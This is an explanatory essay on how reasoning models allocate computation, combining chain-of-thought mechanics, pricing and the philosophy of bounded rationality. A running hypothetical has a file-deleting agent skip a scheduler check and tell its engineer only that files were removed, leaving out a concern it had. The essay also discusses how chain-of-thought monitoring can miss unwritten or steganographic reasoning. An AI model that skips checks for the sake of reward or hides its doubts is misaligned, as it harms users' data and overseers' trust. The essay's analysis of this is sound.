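# Which inferences reasoning models should draw, and how they spend limited computation on reasoning and tool calls

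## What reasoning models do, and three ways a step can be missing

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps help a great deal with mathematics, programming and long practical tasks. They also take time and cost money, so a model can write only a limited number of them and never draws most of the inferences its information supports. This is usually harmless because most of those inferences are unimportant, but occasionally the model misses one that matters.

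### How a reasoning model gets to an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, puts one token at about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The model produces one token at a time. It runs all the text so far through its network, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. It then repeats the process on the longer text, which includes everything it has already written.

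That loop is why intermediate steps are useful. In Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, a Claude model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It divides 1071 by 462, which leaves 147, then 462 by 147, which leaves 21, then 147 by 21, which leaves 0, so the answer is 21. Each division uses the remainder from the one before, which is already in the text.

The text of such steps is the model's chain of thought (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working memory, which is a fairly exact comparison. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. Results computed near the top can return to the bottom only through a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the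 text, while a short one can take place entirely inside the network.

A reasoning model gives its answer after the chain of thought. *JudgeRLVR* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, describes the chain of thought as detailed working, with tentative branches and corrections, and the answer as a tidier response that presents a clear argument and the result.

Nobody has to write model solutions for the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the core of it is simple enough to set down. Take a question with a known answer and have the model attempt it sixteen times. Give each attempt a reward by a fixed rule: in mathematics, whether the final answer matches; in programming, whether the code passes a set of tests. (Attempts also earn a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.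 Suppose that all sixteen do.) Then compute an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (its reward − the mean reward of the sixteen) / (the standard deviation of the sixteen rewards)

Finally, training adjusts the network so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and four of the sixteen attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Other verifiers, such as a proof checker or a second model trained to grade, can replace the answer key (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

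The advantage applies to the whole attempt, and the rule does not score individual steps. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) says this sort of training "reinforces any reasoning trace" that yields a correct answer. A correct attempt therefore scores the same even if it includes a pointless detour or skips a check and happens to be right. Over many questions, training still favors useful checks, because attempts that contain them succeed more often, and DeepSeek's model began verifying its work without being told to. Some developers add a length penalty, which lowers the score for longer reasoning.

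### Derivations, checks and tool calls

Dividing 462 by 147 is a derivation, a step that gets something new from what the model already has. A check tests an earlier step, a premise or a planned action. For example, after reaching 21, the model could note that 1071 is 21 × 51, that 462 is 21 × 22, and that 51 and 22 have no common factor. This doesn't change the answer, but it gives better reason to rely on it.

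A tool call is a request to an outside program. For example, the model could write one line of code that computes the divisor and send it to a code interpreter to run. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only writes a structured request that names the tool and the inputs. Other software carries out the operation and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and continues, perhaps with another call. A system that works through a task in this loop is an agent. Unlike reasoning alone, tools can fetch outside facts, such as the current contents of a database, and act on the world by sending an email or overwriting a file.

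A step can be both a check and a tool call, because "check" describes the step's purpose and "tool call" describes how it is done. For example, a model might find a divisor by hand and then run code to confirm it.

### What a step costs

Customers pay for every token of the chain of thought, including the ones they never see. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. OpenAI tells programmers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At the Claude price, 500 tokens of reasoning cost two cents and 30,000 cost $1.20. The reasoning often costs more than the answer. In a sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of the same guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The user also has to wait for the reasoning, because the model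 writes one token at a time. Anthropic charges double for a mode that writes up to two and a half times as fast, so speed evidently matters to some customers.

Tool calls add their own charges. A web search costs Anthropic's customers one cent plus the cost of the tokens in the results. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which adds two cents at the Fable 5.2 rate, and those tokens count as input again in later turns of the conversation. Each call also takes at least one extra round trip between the model and the outside software. These sums are small, but an agent that works for days may have to decide thousands of times whether to make a call.

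A customer can cap spending with a token budget, which limits the tokens a model may use on one problem or on several together. OpenAI warns that a model may use the whole budget on reasoning and stop before it starts the answer, and the customer still pays. It advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer less strict "effort" settings, which make a model more or less likely to reason at length. Within a setting, the amount of reasoning still depends largely on the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude may answer a simple factual question without reasoning but reason at length about a hard debugging problem. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message makes reasoning less likely.

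A model's allocation policy is the pattern of which steps, checks and tool calls it spends computation on and which it leaves out. Customers impose part of the policy through budgets, settings and prompts, and the model learns the rest in training. The learned part is the model's tendency, at any point in the text, to produce a next token that continues a derivation, begins a check, opens a tool call or ends the reasoning. It need not involve a separate component that weighs these options.

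### Old files on a server

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and an engineer tells an agent to delete every file in one folder that nobody has changed for ninety days. The agent can list the files with their dates, delete them, and query the scheduler, which starts the company's routine jobs and records which files each job reads. The listing shows forty files that have gone unchanged for more than ninety days, including a table of tax rates last changed fourteen months ago.

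An old file can still be in use. For example, a payroll job might read the tax table every month without ever changing it. The agent can infer from what it already knows about files and dates that some live job may need one of the forty files, but it can find out whether any job does only by querying the scheduler. So before it deletes anything, the agent could take two steps, first deriving this possibility and then checking it with a tool call. The query would take a few seconds and cost a few cents at most, while losing the tax table might cost much more.

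Now suppose that the agent deletes the files without making a query and tells the engineer that it has removed forty old files and freed 200 gigabytes. Quite different runs could end with this message.

In the **undrawn** case, the agent compares each date with the limit, finds forty matches and deletes them. It never considers, in its text or in the computation behind it, that a job might be live.

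**Unwritten.** The possibility affects the agent's choice, but the chain of thought contains only the comparison of dates. Perhaps the word "tax" in a file name triggers activity in the neural network associated with files in use. If training has rewarded finishing tasks, that activity could make the agent less likely to open the scheduler, since a query might turn up a reason not to finish. An unwritten inference isn't always harmful. The same activity might lead an agent to move the files to a recycling folder instead of erasing them, again without writing down why.

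**Unreported.** The chain of thought includes a sentence such as "A scheduled job may still read some of these, but the instruction only mentions age." The agent goes ahead and omits this from its message to the engineer. It drew the implication but skipped the check, and because it didn't tell the engineer, she had no chance to run the query herself.

| | What a reader of the reasoning finds | What the user finds |
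|---|---|---|
| Undrawn | a comparison of dates | "Removed 40 old files" |
| Unwritten | a comparison of dates | "Removed 40 old files" |
| Unreported | a comparison of dates and a remark about live jobs | "Removed 40 old files" |

The engineer can't tell these runs apart until payroll fails. She can't read the raw chain of thought either, because Anthropic and OpenAI give customers only a summary, and on Anthropic's newer models a programmer has to request even that. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, and it could also omit the remark about live jobs. The model's developer can read the raw text and run automated monitors over it. Outsiders seldom can, though Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention a pilot in which developers shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

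Training may treat a model's reasoning and its answer differently, so it is not surprising that the two can diverge. When DeepSeek turned its model into a general assistant, it scored helpfulness only on the final summary. Korbak and colleagues note that a chain of thought may contain information that training explicitly rewards the model for leaving out of its output. Their example is an intention to misbehave, but a model could also leave out a doubt about its work when it reports that a task is done.

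### When the text is silent

A reader who has the raw reasoning text can easily spot an inference that the model wrote there but didn't report. If the inference is missing from the raw text too, reading more carefully won't show whether the model never drew it or drew it without writing it down.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models write out their reasoning. On some tasks the model *needs* to write its steps down, because the series is too long to fit inside the network. On others it only has a *propensity* to write them. "Old does not mean unused" is a single short step, and nothing in the design of a transformer requires the model to write it down. Whether it appears depends on the model's habits, so its absence from the text is weak evidence that the network did not compute it. Models can also leave more kinds of inference unwritten now than when Korbak and colleagues wrote.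 Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that its GPT-6 Astra can do a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought.

A chain of thought that looks complete may still not match the computation, and Davies and Bearman describe several ways this can happen. The network may settle on deletion as soon as it receives the listing, so that the comparison of dates only justifies the choice afterward. The tokens may give the network room to compute something that the words don't express. Or the exact choice of words may carry hidden content, which is called steganography. In any of these cases, the engineer's agent could produce the same innocuous list of dates.

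This limits what we can learn from grading transcripts. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) count omitted steps, missing evidence and premature stopping all as "under-reasoning", and they had another model assign the label from each run's transcript. That is a sensible way to assess whether an agent did enough before it acted. But such a judge would have to give the same label to the run where the model never drew the inference and the run where it drew the inference without writing it down, because their transcripts are identical.

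To tell them apart, an investigator needs more than the text of one run. She could give the tax table a dull name, run the agent many times under each name, and see whether its behaviour changes without its written reasoning mentioning the name. If it does, the name had an effect that the agent did not write down, though not necessarily by making it think about live jobs. If the behaviour doesn't change, the possibility may never have occurred to the agent, or the file name may have been the wrong thing to vary.

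## Which implications a limited reasoner ought to draw

When payroll fails, the engineer will blame the agent for not realizing that a live job might need one of those files. She won't blame it for missing thousands of other implications, such as that the tax table is older than the file listed above it or that forty is an even number, although the agent could have worked these two out just as easily. Philosophers have long argued about which implications people ought to draw. They can explain quite well why a reasoner may ignore trivia, but they have much more trouble with important implications that nobody has asked about.

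### Believing everything that follows

The strictest view is that a rational reasoner's beliefs ought to have deductive closure, meaning that they include everything that follows logically from them. One argument for this view is that whatever follows from true premises is true, so a reasoner that started with only true beliefs could never acquire a false belief by adding their consequences.

A reasoner that tried to draw every implication of its beliefs would never finish, even if it started with a single belief. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true whatever Q is. For example, the belief that the tax table is fourteen months old implies that the table is fourteen months old or Lima is in Norway, and any other sentence could replace the one about Lima. More speed or memory wouldn't help, because there are infinitely many such sentences.

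Real reasoners also start with beliefs that are only probably true, so closure can require them to believe something that is probably false. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) points out in *Logic and Reasoning* that a conclusion can be less probable than any of the premises that imply it. Twenty independent beliefs that are each 95 percent likely have about a 36 percent chance of all being true, yet closure requires believing that all twenty are.

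Perhaps a person can believe things without ever having thought of them. Most people have never considered whether 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, but Harman would say that they believe it implicitly, because their explicit beliefs obviously imply it. Implicit beliefs take up no memory, so there is no limit to how many a person can have. But they may not affect what the believer does. The agent that deleted the tax table arguably believed implicitly that an old file can still be in use.

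Even checking whether beliefs are consistent can take more computation than a limited reasoner has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are about 1.4 × 10^42 cases to check, which would take an extremely fast computer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes these cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2^140, the number of ways to assign "true" or "false" to 140 propositions.) Cleverer methods settle many such problems quickly, but no known method is fast on all of them.

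Most formal models of decision making assume logical omniscience, meaning that a person knows everything that follows from their commitments. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so anyone whose degrees of belief obey the theory is certain of every theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 complaint about this by Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory. Savage pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

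Wolfgang Schwarz cautions in *Logical omniscience* that nobody observes degrees of belief directly. We observe people saying they don't know the twelfth digit of π, miscounting their change and making stupid moves at chess. Any replacement for the standard theory has to explain this behavior.

### Harman's argument from clutter

Harman makes the classic case against closure in *Change in View* (1986) by separating logic from reasoning. Logic is about which propositions imply which others, while reasoning is about changing one's mind. If P is true, and Q is true whenever P is, then Q is true. But it doesn't follow that someone who believes the first two things should come to believe Q, because Q might be absurd. For example, an agent that infers from a file's date that somebody edited it in 1887 should doubt the date.

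Where the conclusion isn't absurd, Harman has a second reason for not drawing it:

1. A reasoner has limited time and memory.
2. Most of what follows from its beliefs is trivial.
3. One should not clutter one's mind with trivialities.
4. So there is no duty to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs.

The first premise sounds undeniable, but it is less clear which resource is supposed to run out. In *In Defense of Clutter*, Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) doubt that a few pointless beliefs would take up too much space in human memory, but take more seriously the idea that they make useful beliefs harder to find. There is some evidence that memories compete. In a 1999 experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people read twenty "facts" about a fictional island, and those who practiced ten of them later remembered the other ten worse than people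 who had practiced none. However, the practice caused this difference, not simply having more in memory. Time is a safer basis for the premise, since drawing an inference takes time whether or not anyone stores the result.

An implication is trivial only in relation to somebody's interests. Jane Friedman, who has developed Harman's principle furthest, calls a proposition "junk" for a person at a given time if settling whether it is true would serve none of that person's interests. Whether it will rain in Miami is junk for most people until they book a flight there. Harman's own Interest Condition, as Feldman (1989) reports in a review of Harman's book, is that one should add a belief only if one *is interested* in whether it is true. The two tests can give different results, because people are often uninterested in things that it would serve their interests to know.

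Balcerak Jackson and colleagues argue mainly against the third premise. Suppose a woman has excellent evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains her neighbor will take an umbrella to work. She has no interest in his umbrella, but the question of whether he will take it crosses her mind, and the answer is obvious. Surely she may conclude that he will, but Friedman's version of the principle forbids this because the proposition is junk.

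Friedman's defenders could reply that if the woman is asking, she must be interested. That doesn't seem true in general, because questions come to mind for many reasons, such as overhearing a name on a bus. They could insist that asking a question is itself a way of being interested in it. But then any belief, however useless, becomes permissible as soon as someone wonders about it, and the principle no longer has much to do with saving resources.

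Friedman gives a better example of her own. Someone needs to make an exact count of the windows on the Chrysler Building quickly. People are streaming in and out of Grand Central Station nearby, and if she starts forming beliefs about them, she will lose her place. Friedman concludes that the counter ought not to form those beliefs. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that the counter shouldn't get distracted, but they think the mistake comes earlier. By the time she concludes that more people are leaving than arriving, she has already wondered about it and looked away from the windows, and drawing the conclusion takes almost no further effort.

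They therefore propose applying the rule to questions instead of beliefs. If a question is junk for someone, she ought not to ask or consider it. In another example, a person must read a book of bird trivia closely because it contains hidden directions to a large sum of money. She does nothing wrong if she picks up facts about birds on the way, but she ought not to stop to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers. They mean "ought" fairly mildly. Someone employed to inquire would get a bad review for this but might keep the job. This seems a real improvement on Harman, and it suits reasoning models, which use most of their computation to pursue a question and very little to state the answer.

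Even if nobody has to believe all the consequences of her beliefs, perhaps everyone has to believe the obvious ones. Feldman shows that this weaker rule doesn't require believing every consequence. Harman thought it did, because a long enough chain of obvious steps can reach any consequence. Suppose P obviously implies Q and Q obviously implies R, but R isn't obvious from P. Someone who believes P ought to believe Q, but the rule doesn't require her to believe R until she actually believes Q.

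Feldman is right about the logic, but the rule still fails. Once the woman believes Q, as the rule requires, she must also believe R, and then whatever is obvious from R. She can't even finish drawing the obvious consequences of P, because they include "P or S" for every S. If implicit beliefs count, she can satisfy the rule easily, but then it never requires her to do any thinking.

One might still object to arguing, as Harman does, that rationality can't require closure because closure is too hard. *Harman's hardness arguments* (Millgram, 1991) illustrates the pitfalls of this kind of reasoning. It seems to assume that people ought to do only what they can, and some philosophers deny this principle where belief is concerned. If a mother can't bring herself to face the evidence that her son committed a crime, the evidence still supports the belief that he did. Closure may likewise be a correct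 ideal that everyone falls short of. Thorstad (2024) notes that on one reading the two sides needn't disagree, because ideal and bounded rationality are different kinds of assessment. That may well be so, but a reasoner deciding what to think about next can't use an ideal under which every omission is equally a failure.

### Some inferences but not all

Harman gives reasons for leaving inferences out. In *Minimal Rationality*, published in the same year, Cherniak also asks how many a reasoner has to make. A creature that made none would hardly count as having beliefs, since its beliefs wouldn't help anyone predict what it did, and no creature could make them all. Cherniak instead requires an agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that are apparently appropriate given its beliefs and desires, and sets the same standard for its actions. In *Feasible Inferences*, Cherniak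 describes the required ability as having a "cluster structure", meaning that an agent has to be able to make some inferences, but there needn't be any particular inference that every agent can make.

This is realistic but undemanding. The philosopher Anthony Appiah worried that such conditions are too weak to describe an agent at all. Cherniak's condition for consistency, for example, requires only that an agent sometimes eliminate some of its contradictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with someone who meets this condition by removing a few inconsistent beliefs, but only on Tuesdays.

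Cherniak's remedy is a theory of which inferences are feasible. Cherniak (1983) argues that what rationality requires depends partly on how human memory is actually structured. The more readily available a piece of information is, the more a person ought to do with it, so someone who has two premises in mind at once has less excuse for missing what they jointly imply than someone who learned them years apart. According to the encyclopedia, this probably doesn't settle much, because people differ. It is unclear, for example, whether Alice must draw an inference that is obvious to her but wouldn't be to a typical person.

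Another difficulty is that feasibility depends on how hard an inference is, not on how much it matters. "One of these old files may still be in use" is about as easy to infer as "forty is an even number", so feasibility can't explain why the first is obligatory. The obligation has to come from the words "apparently appropriate", and Cherniak's condition requires only some of the apparently appropriate inferences.

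### Weighing costs against benefits

David Thorstad, a philosopher who works on bounded rationality, makes importance part of the standard for inquiry. In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, he outlines an account that treats inquiry like any other activity. An inquiry is right if it does the most good in expectation, with probabilities derived from the agent's total evidence. It is rational if the agent also undertakes it for the reasons that make it right, so someone who happens on a useful line of thought at random hasn't been rational. The goods that count include knowledge, understanding, health and wealth.

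Thorstad applies this test to the process of inquiry, not to the resulting beliefs. Wondering about a neighbor's umbrella may be a waste of time, but a person who has wondered about it should still believe what the evidence supports. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues more or less agree with him on this.

The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* restates Harman's reasons for avoiding clutter as three drawbacks: wasted effort, overfilled storage and slower retrieval from memory. This makes the dispute over storage less important, because if memory turns out to be plentiful, that drawback shrinks and the others remain. Thorstad also doesn't need a separate rule for how much logic a person must know. He draws on discussions of chess, where the rules already determine the best move but nobody can calculate far enough to find it. Overlooking a mate in one is careless, but a player who misses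 a mate in thirty has probably spent her time sensibly.

Because the account also weighs benefits, it can require a reasoner to draw some inferences as well as excuse it for not drawing others. It implies that, other things being equal, a reasoner should think longer about more important matters. Harman's rules against clutter do not imply this.

Thorstad's account may ask too much. In a symposium on his book (Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*), Z Quanbeck argues that if only the best inquiry is rational, people should stop reading celebrity gossip and work out how to do the most good, and almost everyone is irrational almost all the time. Thorstad replies that any theory that tells people to do what they have most reason to do is hard to follow, and that good options are often easy to find even when the best one isn't. He accepts that his account forbids counting blades of grass, but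 is unsure about reading gossip. His reply is fair, but it weakens the standard, because a reasoner that has done "fairly well" may still have missed the one thing that mattered.

### Three robots and a bomb

All these proposals assume that a reasoner can tell which implications deserve attention. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates how hard this is with a story about a robot called R1. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery, and the bomb goes off. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon, but it never worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too. Retellings sometimes say, incorrectly, that R1 failed to notice the bomb.

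The designers build a second robot that considers the side effects of its plans. It is still deducing them when the bomb explodes, having just established that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. So the designers build a third robot that can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and ignore the irrelevant ones. In the retelling in Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), this robot is still identifying all the implications it should ignore when its bomb explodes.

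Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. The name originally referred to a narrower puzzle in logic: how to describe an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the broader problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. People manage this most of the time, but it is hard to explain how.

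The third robot is a problem for Harman's critics too. It tries to follow Balcerak Jackson and colleagues' recommendation not to spend time on junk questions. But they count checking one's evidence for and against an answer as a way of considering a question, and a robot that examines each question to see whether it is junk will soon do a lot of that. Sorting implications is itself reasoning, so it uses computation too. To obey the rule, a reasoner needs some process that keeps most questions from coming up at all.

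A reasoning model's learned allocation policy works roughly this way. It makes most questions too improbable to come up, so the model needs no list of things to ignore and avoids the third robot's problem. The model can still make the first robot's mistake if the continuation it needed was one of the improbable ones.

### A backup that has stopped

Suppose the engineer's folder holds four hundred files, including one called "customers_nightly". The name suggests a copy of the customer database that some job replaces every night. The file is seventy-seven days old, so the agent skips it, because the engineer asked only about files that nobody has changed for ninety days. The engineer wanted to free disk space and didn't ask about backups, but a nightly copy this old means that the backups have probably stopped. If a disk fails, the company could lose eleven weeks of customer records.

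Harman's principles let the agent ignore this. The agent may think about the backup, because knowing about it would serve the engineer's interests and so isn't junk for her in Friedman's sense. But a rule against clutter doesn't require the agent to think about it. The Interest Condition may even forbid the belief, since neither the agent nor the engineer is then interested in whether the backups are running.

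Moving the rule from beliefs to questions doesn't change the conclusion. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues say that people needn't ask every question that would serve their interests, because there are far too many. If the question came up, the agent would have to answer it as the evidence suggests, but it may never come up. Cherniak's standard is no stricter. The inference is easy, but it doesn't look appropriate to an agent that wants to free disk space, and even if it did, the agent would only have to draw some such inferences.

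A duty to believe obvious consequences might lead the agent to notice the problem with the backup, if it already believed that a nightly job should have replaced the file. The duty would also require the agent to note which file is older in every pair. Four hundred files make 79,800 pairs. At twenty tokens a pair, this one kind of uninteresting implication would use about 1.6 million tokens, which would cost $64 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

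Thorstad's account ought to do better, since it is the one that factors in the stakes. Its verdict depends on what it means to derive probabilities from the agent's total evidence. That evidence includes the file's name and date, which together make it very likely that the backups have stopped. If the probabilities reflect everything the evidence supports, the inference is well worth twenty tokens, and the agent is mistaken not to draw it. But the agent could know this only if it had already drawn the inference, so this reading brings back the logical omniscience that troubled Savage. If the probabilities reflect only what the agent has worked out so far, the expected benefit of looking more closely at one more date is almost zero, and the agent may skip it.

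On the second reading, the agent can reason well and still end up with a belief that its evidence contradicts, such as that nothing in the folder needs attention. Thorstad accepts results like this in The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), where he holds that people could have avoided many irrational beliefs only by inquiring irrationally. His view is plausible when the alternative is to compare 79,800 pairs of dates, but harder to accept when the alternative was one short sentence, even though nothing singled out that sentence in advance.

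Thinking can help in this case, because the agent needed one step to learn something definite that the engineer could act on that afternoon. By contrast, *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) discusses the worry that even mundane decisions may greatly affect the distant future in ways people can't foresee, and looks for a way to go on making ordinary decisions regardless. Someone choosing a breakfast cereal could spend all morning thinking about how the choice will affect the year 3000 and still not know.

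A sign of importance would have helped, provided that spotting it took less computation than drawing the inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rule from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer for pilots who see another aircraft approaching. The pilot finds a scratch on the windshield and dives if the other plane doesn't move relative to it. She can recognize that she needs to act without calculating either plane's path or inferring anything about a collision. The word "nightly" beside an old date could work in the same way for an agent that had learned to react to it.

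Such rules are brittle because they work only in certain situations. The encyclopedia points out that a reasoner that keeps checking whether to override them may use up the effort they were supposed to save. Still, they suggest that Thorstad's account, which covers every feature of an agent, is better used to judge habits than single inferences. Nobody can say in advance what the next inference will be worth, but people have some idea of how often backups fail silently and how much harm that does, so they can judge whether a habit of checking odd dates is worth having. For an agent that works on servers, it probably is. The habit would catch this backup but miss one that wrote an empty file with a fresh date every night. An agent that passed over that file would have followed a sensible policy, even though the company lost its records.

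## The value of one more step of reasoning

Decision theorists had a way to weigh the benefit of a check against the effort it takes long before language models existed. In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a piece of information is worth to someone who has to make a decision. Two years later James Matheson applied the idea to computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to choose which lines of play a chess program should examine, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) recount in *Selecting Computations*. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built the idea into game-playing programs. Researchers call this rational metareasoning because it is reasoning about which reasoning to do.

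### The rule

A reasoner has to choose an action. Before it does, it can carry out computations that may change its estimate of how well each action would turn out. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the outcome from a further step of reasoning, minus the cost of that step. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it like this, give or take some notation:

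VOC(c, b) = E[ max E(U(a) | b′) − max E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

- b is what the reasoner believes now, including how likely it takes various outcomes to be.
- c is a computation it could carry out next.
- b′ is what it would believe afterward. It can't know this in advance, so the outer E averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability.
- a is an action and U(a) is its utility, meaning how good the outcome would be. E(U(a) | b) is the utility the reasoner expects from the action given its present beliefs, and "max" picks out the action for which this is highest.
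- cost(c) is the time or money the computation uses, in the same units as utility.

The bracket therefore compares what the best action will be worth after the computation with what the best action is worth now. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the rule for using the formula. The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, recalculates the values from its new beliefs, and repeats this until no computation has a positive value. It then takes the action that looks best.

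A computation is therefore worth something only if it might change the choice of action. Suppose an agent would delete some files whatever a step revealed. The step might make the agent more or less confident, but if its beliefs are coherent, its current estimate of the value of deleting the files already equals the average of the estimates it might end up with. The bracket is then zero, and the step only uses up resources. Inferring "Forty is an even number" has negative value for this reason, so excluding it requires no separate principle against clutter.

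For a program that plays a game, Russell expresses the benefit of looking further into a rival to the current best move as

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for x from α upward,

where α is the value of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's value after the further search. Results below α drop out, because the program would then keep the move it already prefers. This let the program ignore whole branches of the game. In a small test at Othello against a standard search six moves deep, it won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million.

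### Checking before deleting

The same rule applies to the agent that is about to delete forty old files. Suppose it now needs the engineer's approval to query the scheduler, so a query takes two minutes of her time. Let p be the probability that a live job needs one of the files, and d the probability that the query reveals the job if there is one. Let L be the net loss from deleting a file that a job needs, compared with leaving it alone, and c the time she spends on the query, both measured in minutes of her time.

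Without a query, the agent would delete the files. The query makes a difference only if there is a live job and the query finds it, which has a probability of p × d. The agent then spares the file and avoids the loss. Otherwise it deletes everything, as it would have done anyway. So

value of the query = p × d × L − c.

If p is 0.05, d is 0.9, L is 200 and c is 2, the query is worth 9 − 2 = 7, and the agent should check. If the company keeps a copy of the folder and restoring a file would take only 20 minutes, the value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the agent should go ahead without asking. If the loss is 200 again but jobs seldom read from this folder, so that p is 0.01, the value is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. The query breaks even when p equals c / (d × L). That is about 1.1 percent for the larger loss and 11 percent for the smaller one. (All this assumes that the query never reports a job that doesn't exist.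 False alarms would make it worth less.)

The query's value also depends on what the agent would do without it. With a 5 percent risk of losing 200 minutes, deleting the files is better than leaving them only if the free space is worth more than about ten and a half minutes to the engineer. If the space is worth five minutes, a sensible agent that can't check would leave the files where they are. The query is then useful because it will probably find no live job, so the agent can delete the files, rather than because it might prevent a deletion. The expected gain from the space is 4.75 minutes. Subtracting 1 for the chance that the query misses a live job and 2 for running it leaves a value of 1.75 minutes.

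These calculations count the loss as the engineer would, but a training reward might not. Suppose that training gives the agent one point if every file older than ninety days is gone and nothing otherwise. Losing the tax table doesn't lower this reward, so L is zero and the query is worth −2, whatever p and d are. (Strictly, L is below zero, because sparing the table would forfeit the point.) Under the same rule that led it to check before, the agent should now never check, even if it is certain that payroll needs the table. The theory takes the utilities as given, so it can't correct a reward that leaves out a loss the engineer cares about.

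It also takes the probabilities as given. In the case where the inference isn't drawn, the agent never considers that a job might be live, so it has no p to put into the formula. Thorstad's account of inquiry had the same difficulty with the nightly backup. But a developer who knows how often such folders contain live files can work out whether querying the scheduler is worthwhile in general, and then train or instruct the agent to do it.

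### Steps that pay off only together

The formula gives the value of one more computation as if the reasoner had to act immediately afterward. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) relied on this assumption for a program that soundly beat a standard search at Othello, but they also showed that the assumption is "untenable in general".

Suppose that the scheduler lists folders only by code number, so the agent has to look up the folder's code and then ask which jobs use it. Each lookup takes one minute. The code alone doesn't help the agent decide whether to delete, so the first lookup is worth −1, and an agent that judges one step at a time won't make it. But the two lookups together are worth 9 − 2 = 7, as before.

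Two steps can be valuable together when one alone is worth nothing, even if neither depends on the other. *Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and can run slow simulations of the damage to each. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits costs 20. The manager starts with a 10 percent estimate for each city, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 and she would evacuate. If one simulation shows no serious damage, her estimate falls to 5 percent and the expected cost of not evacuating falls to 1, which is no better than evacuating. A second harmless result would lower the estimate to one in thirty and the expected cost to 0.67, so she would call off the evacuation. Counting the chance that a simulation does predict damage, one run is worth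 zero and two are worth about 0.29 per city, before subtracting the cost of running them.

The one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule continues, the best possible policy continues too. If taking one step and then stopping is better than stopping now, a policy that is free to do anything after that step must do at least as well. The rule is a plausible model of how an agent might come to skip checks, because an agent could value each step correctly by this standard and still check less than it should.

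Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the loss from running one computation, such as the time it takes. In the first version of the example, knowing for certain whether a job is live would be worth p × L = 10 minutes to the agent, so at two minutes a query it should make at most five queries on average. A particular run can go on much longer, because if each new result happens to cancel the one before, the reasoner is back where it started and has the same reason to continue. A reasoner can therefore sensibly spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, though such long runs are very unlikely.

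Researchers can compute the best policy exactly only for small problems, so they use approximations for larger ones. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that considers any number of further computations, as long as they are all about the same action. They tested it on simulated choices among 25 options, where it clearly outperformed the one-step rule. As the penalty for each computation fell, the one-step rule soon stopped improving because it kept reaching points where no single further computation could change its choice. The blinkered policy would handle both the folder codes and the tornado, but it doesn't apply directly to planning, where a single computation may be relevant to many possible plans.

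### The cost of deciding what to compute

To follow the rule, a reasoner has to estimate the value of every possible computation, and those estimates are computations too. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that deciding how to think about a problem is often harder than solving it. Dennett's third robot had this difficulty, as it was still sorting out what to ignore when its bomb went off.

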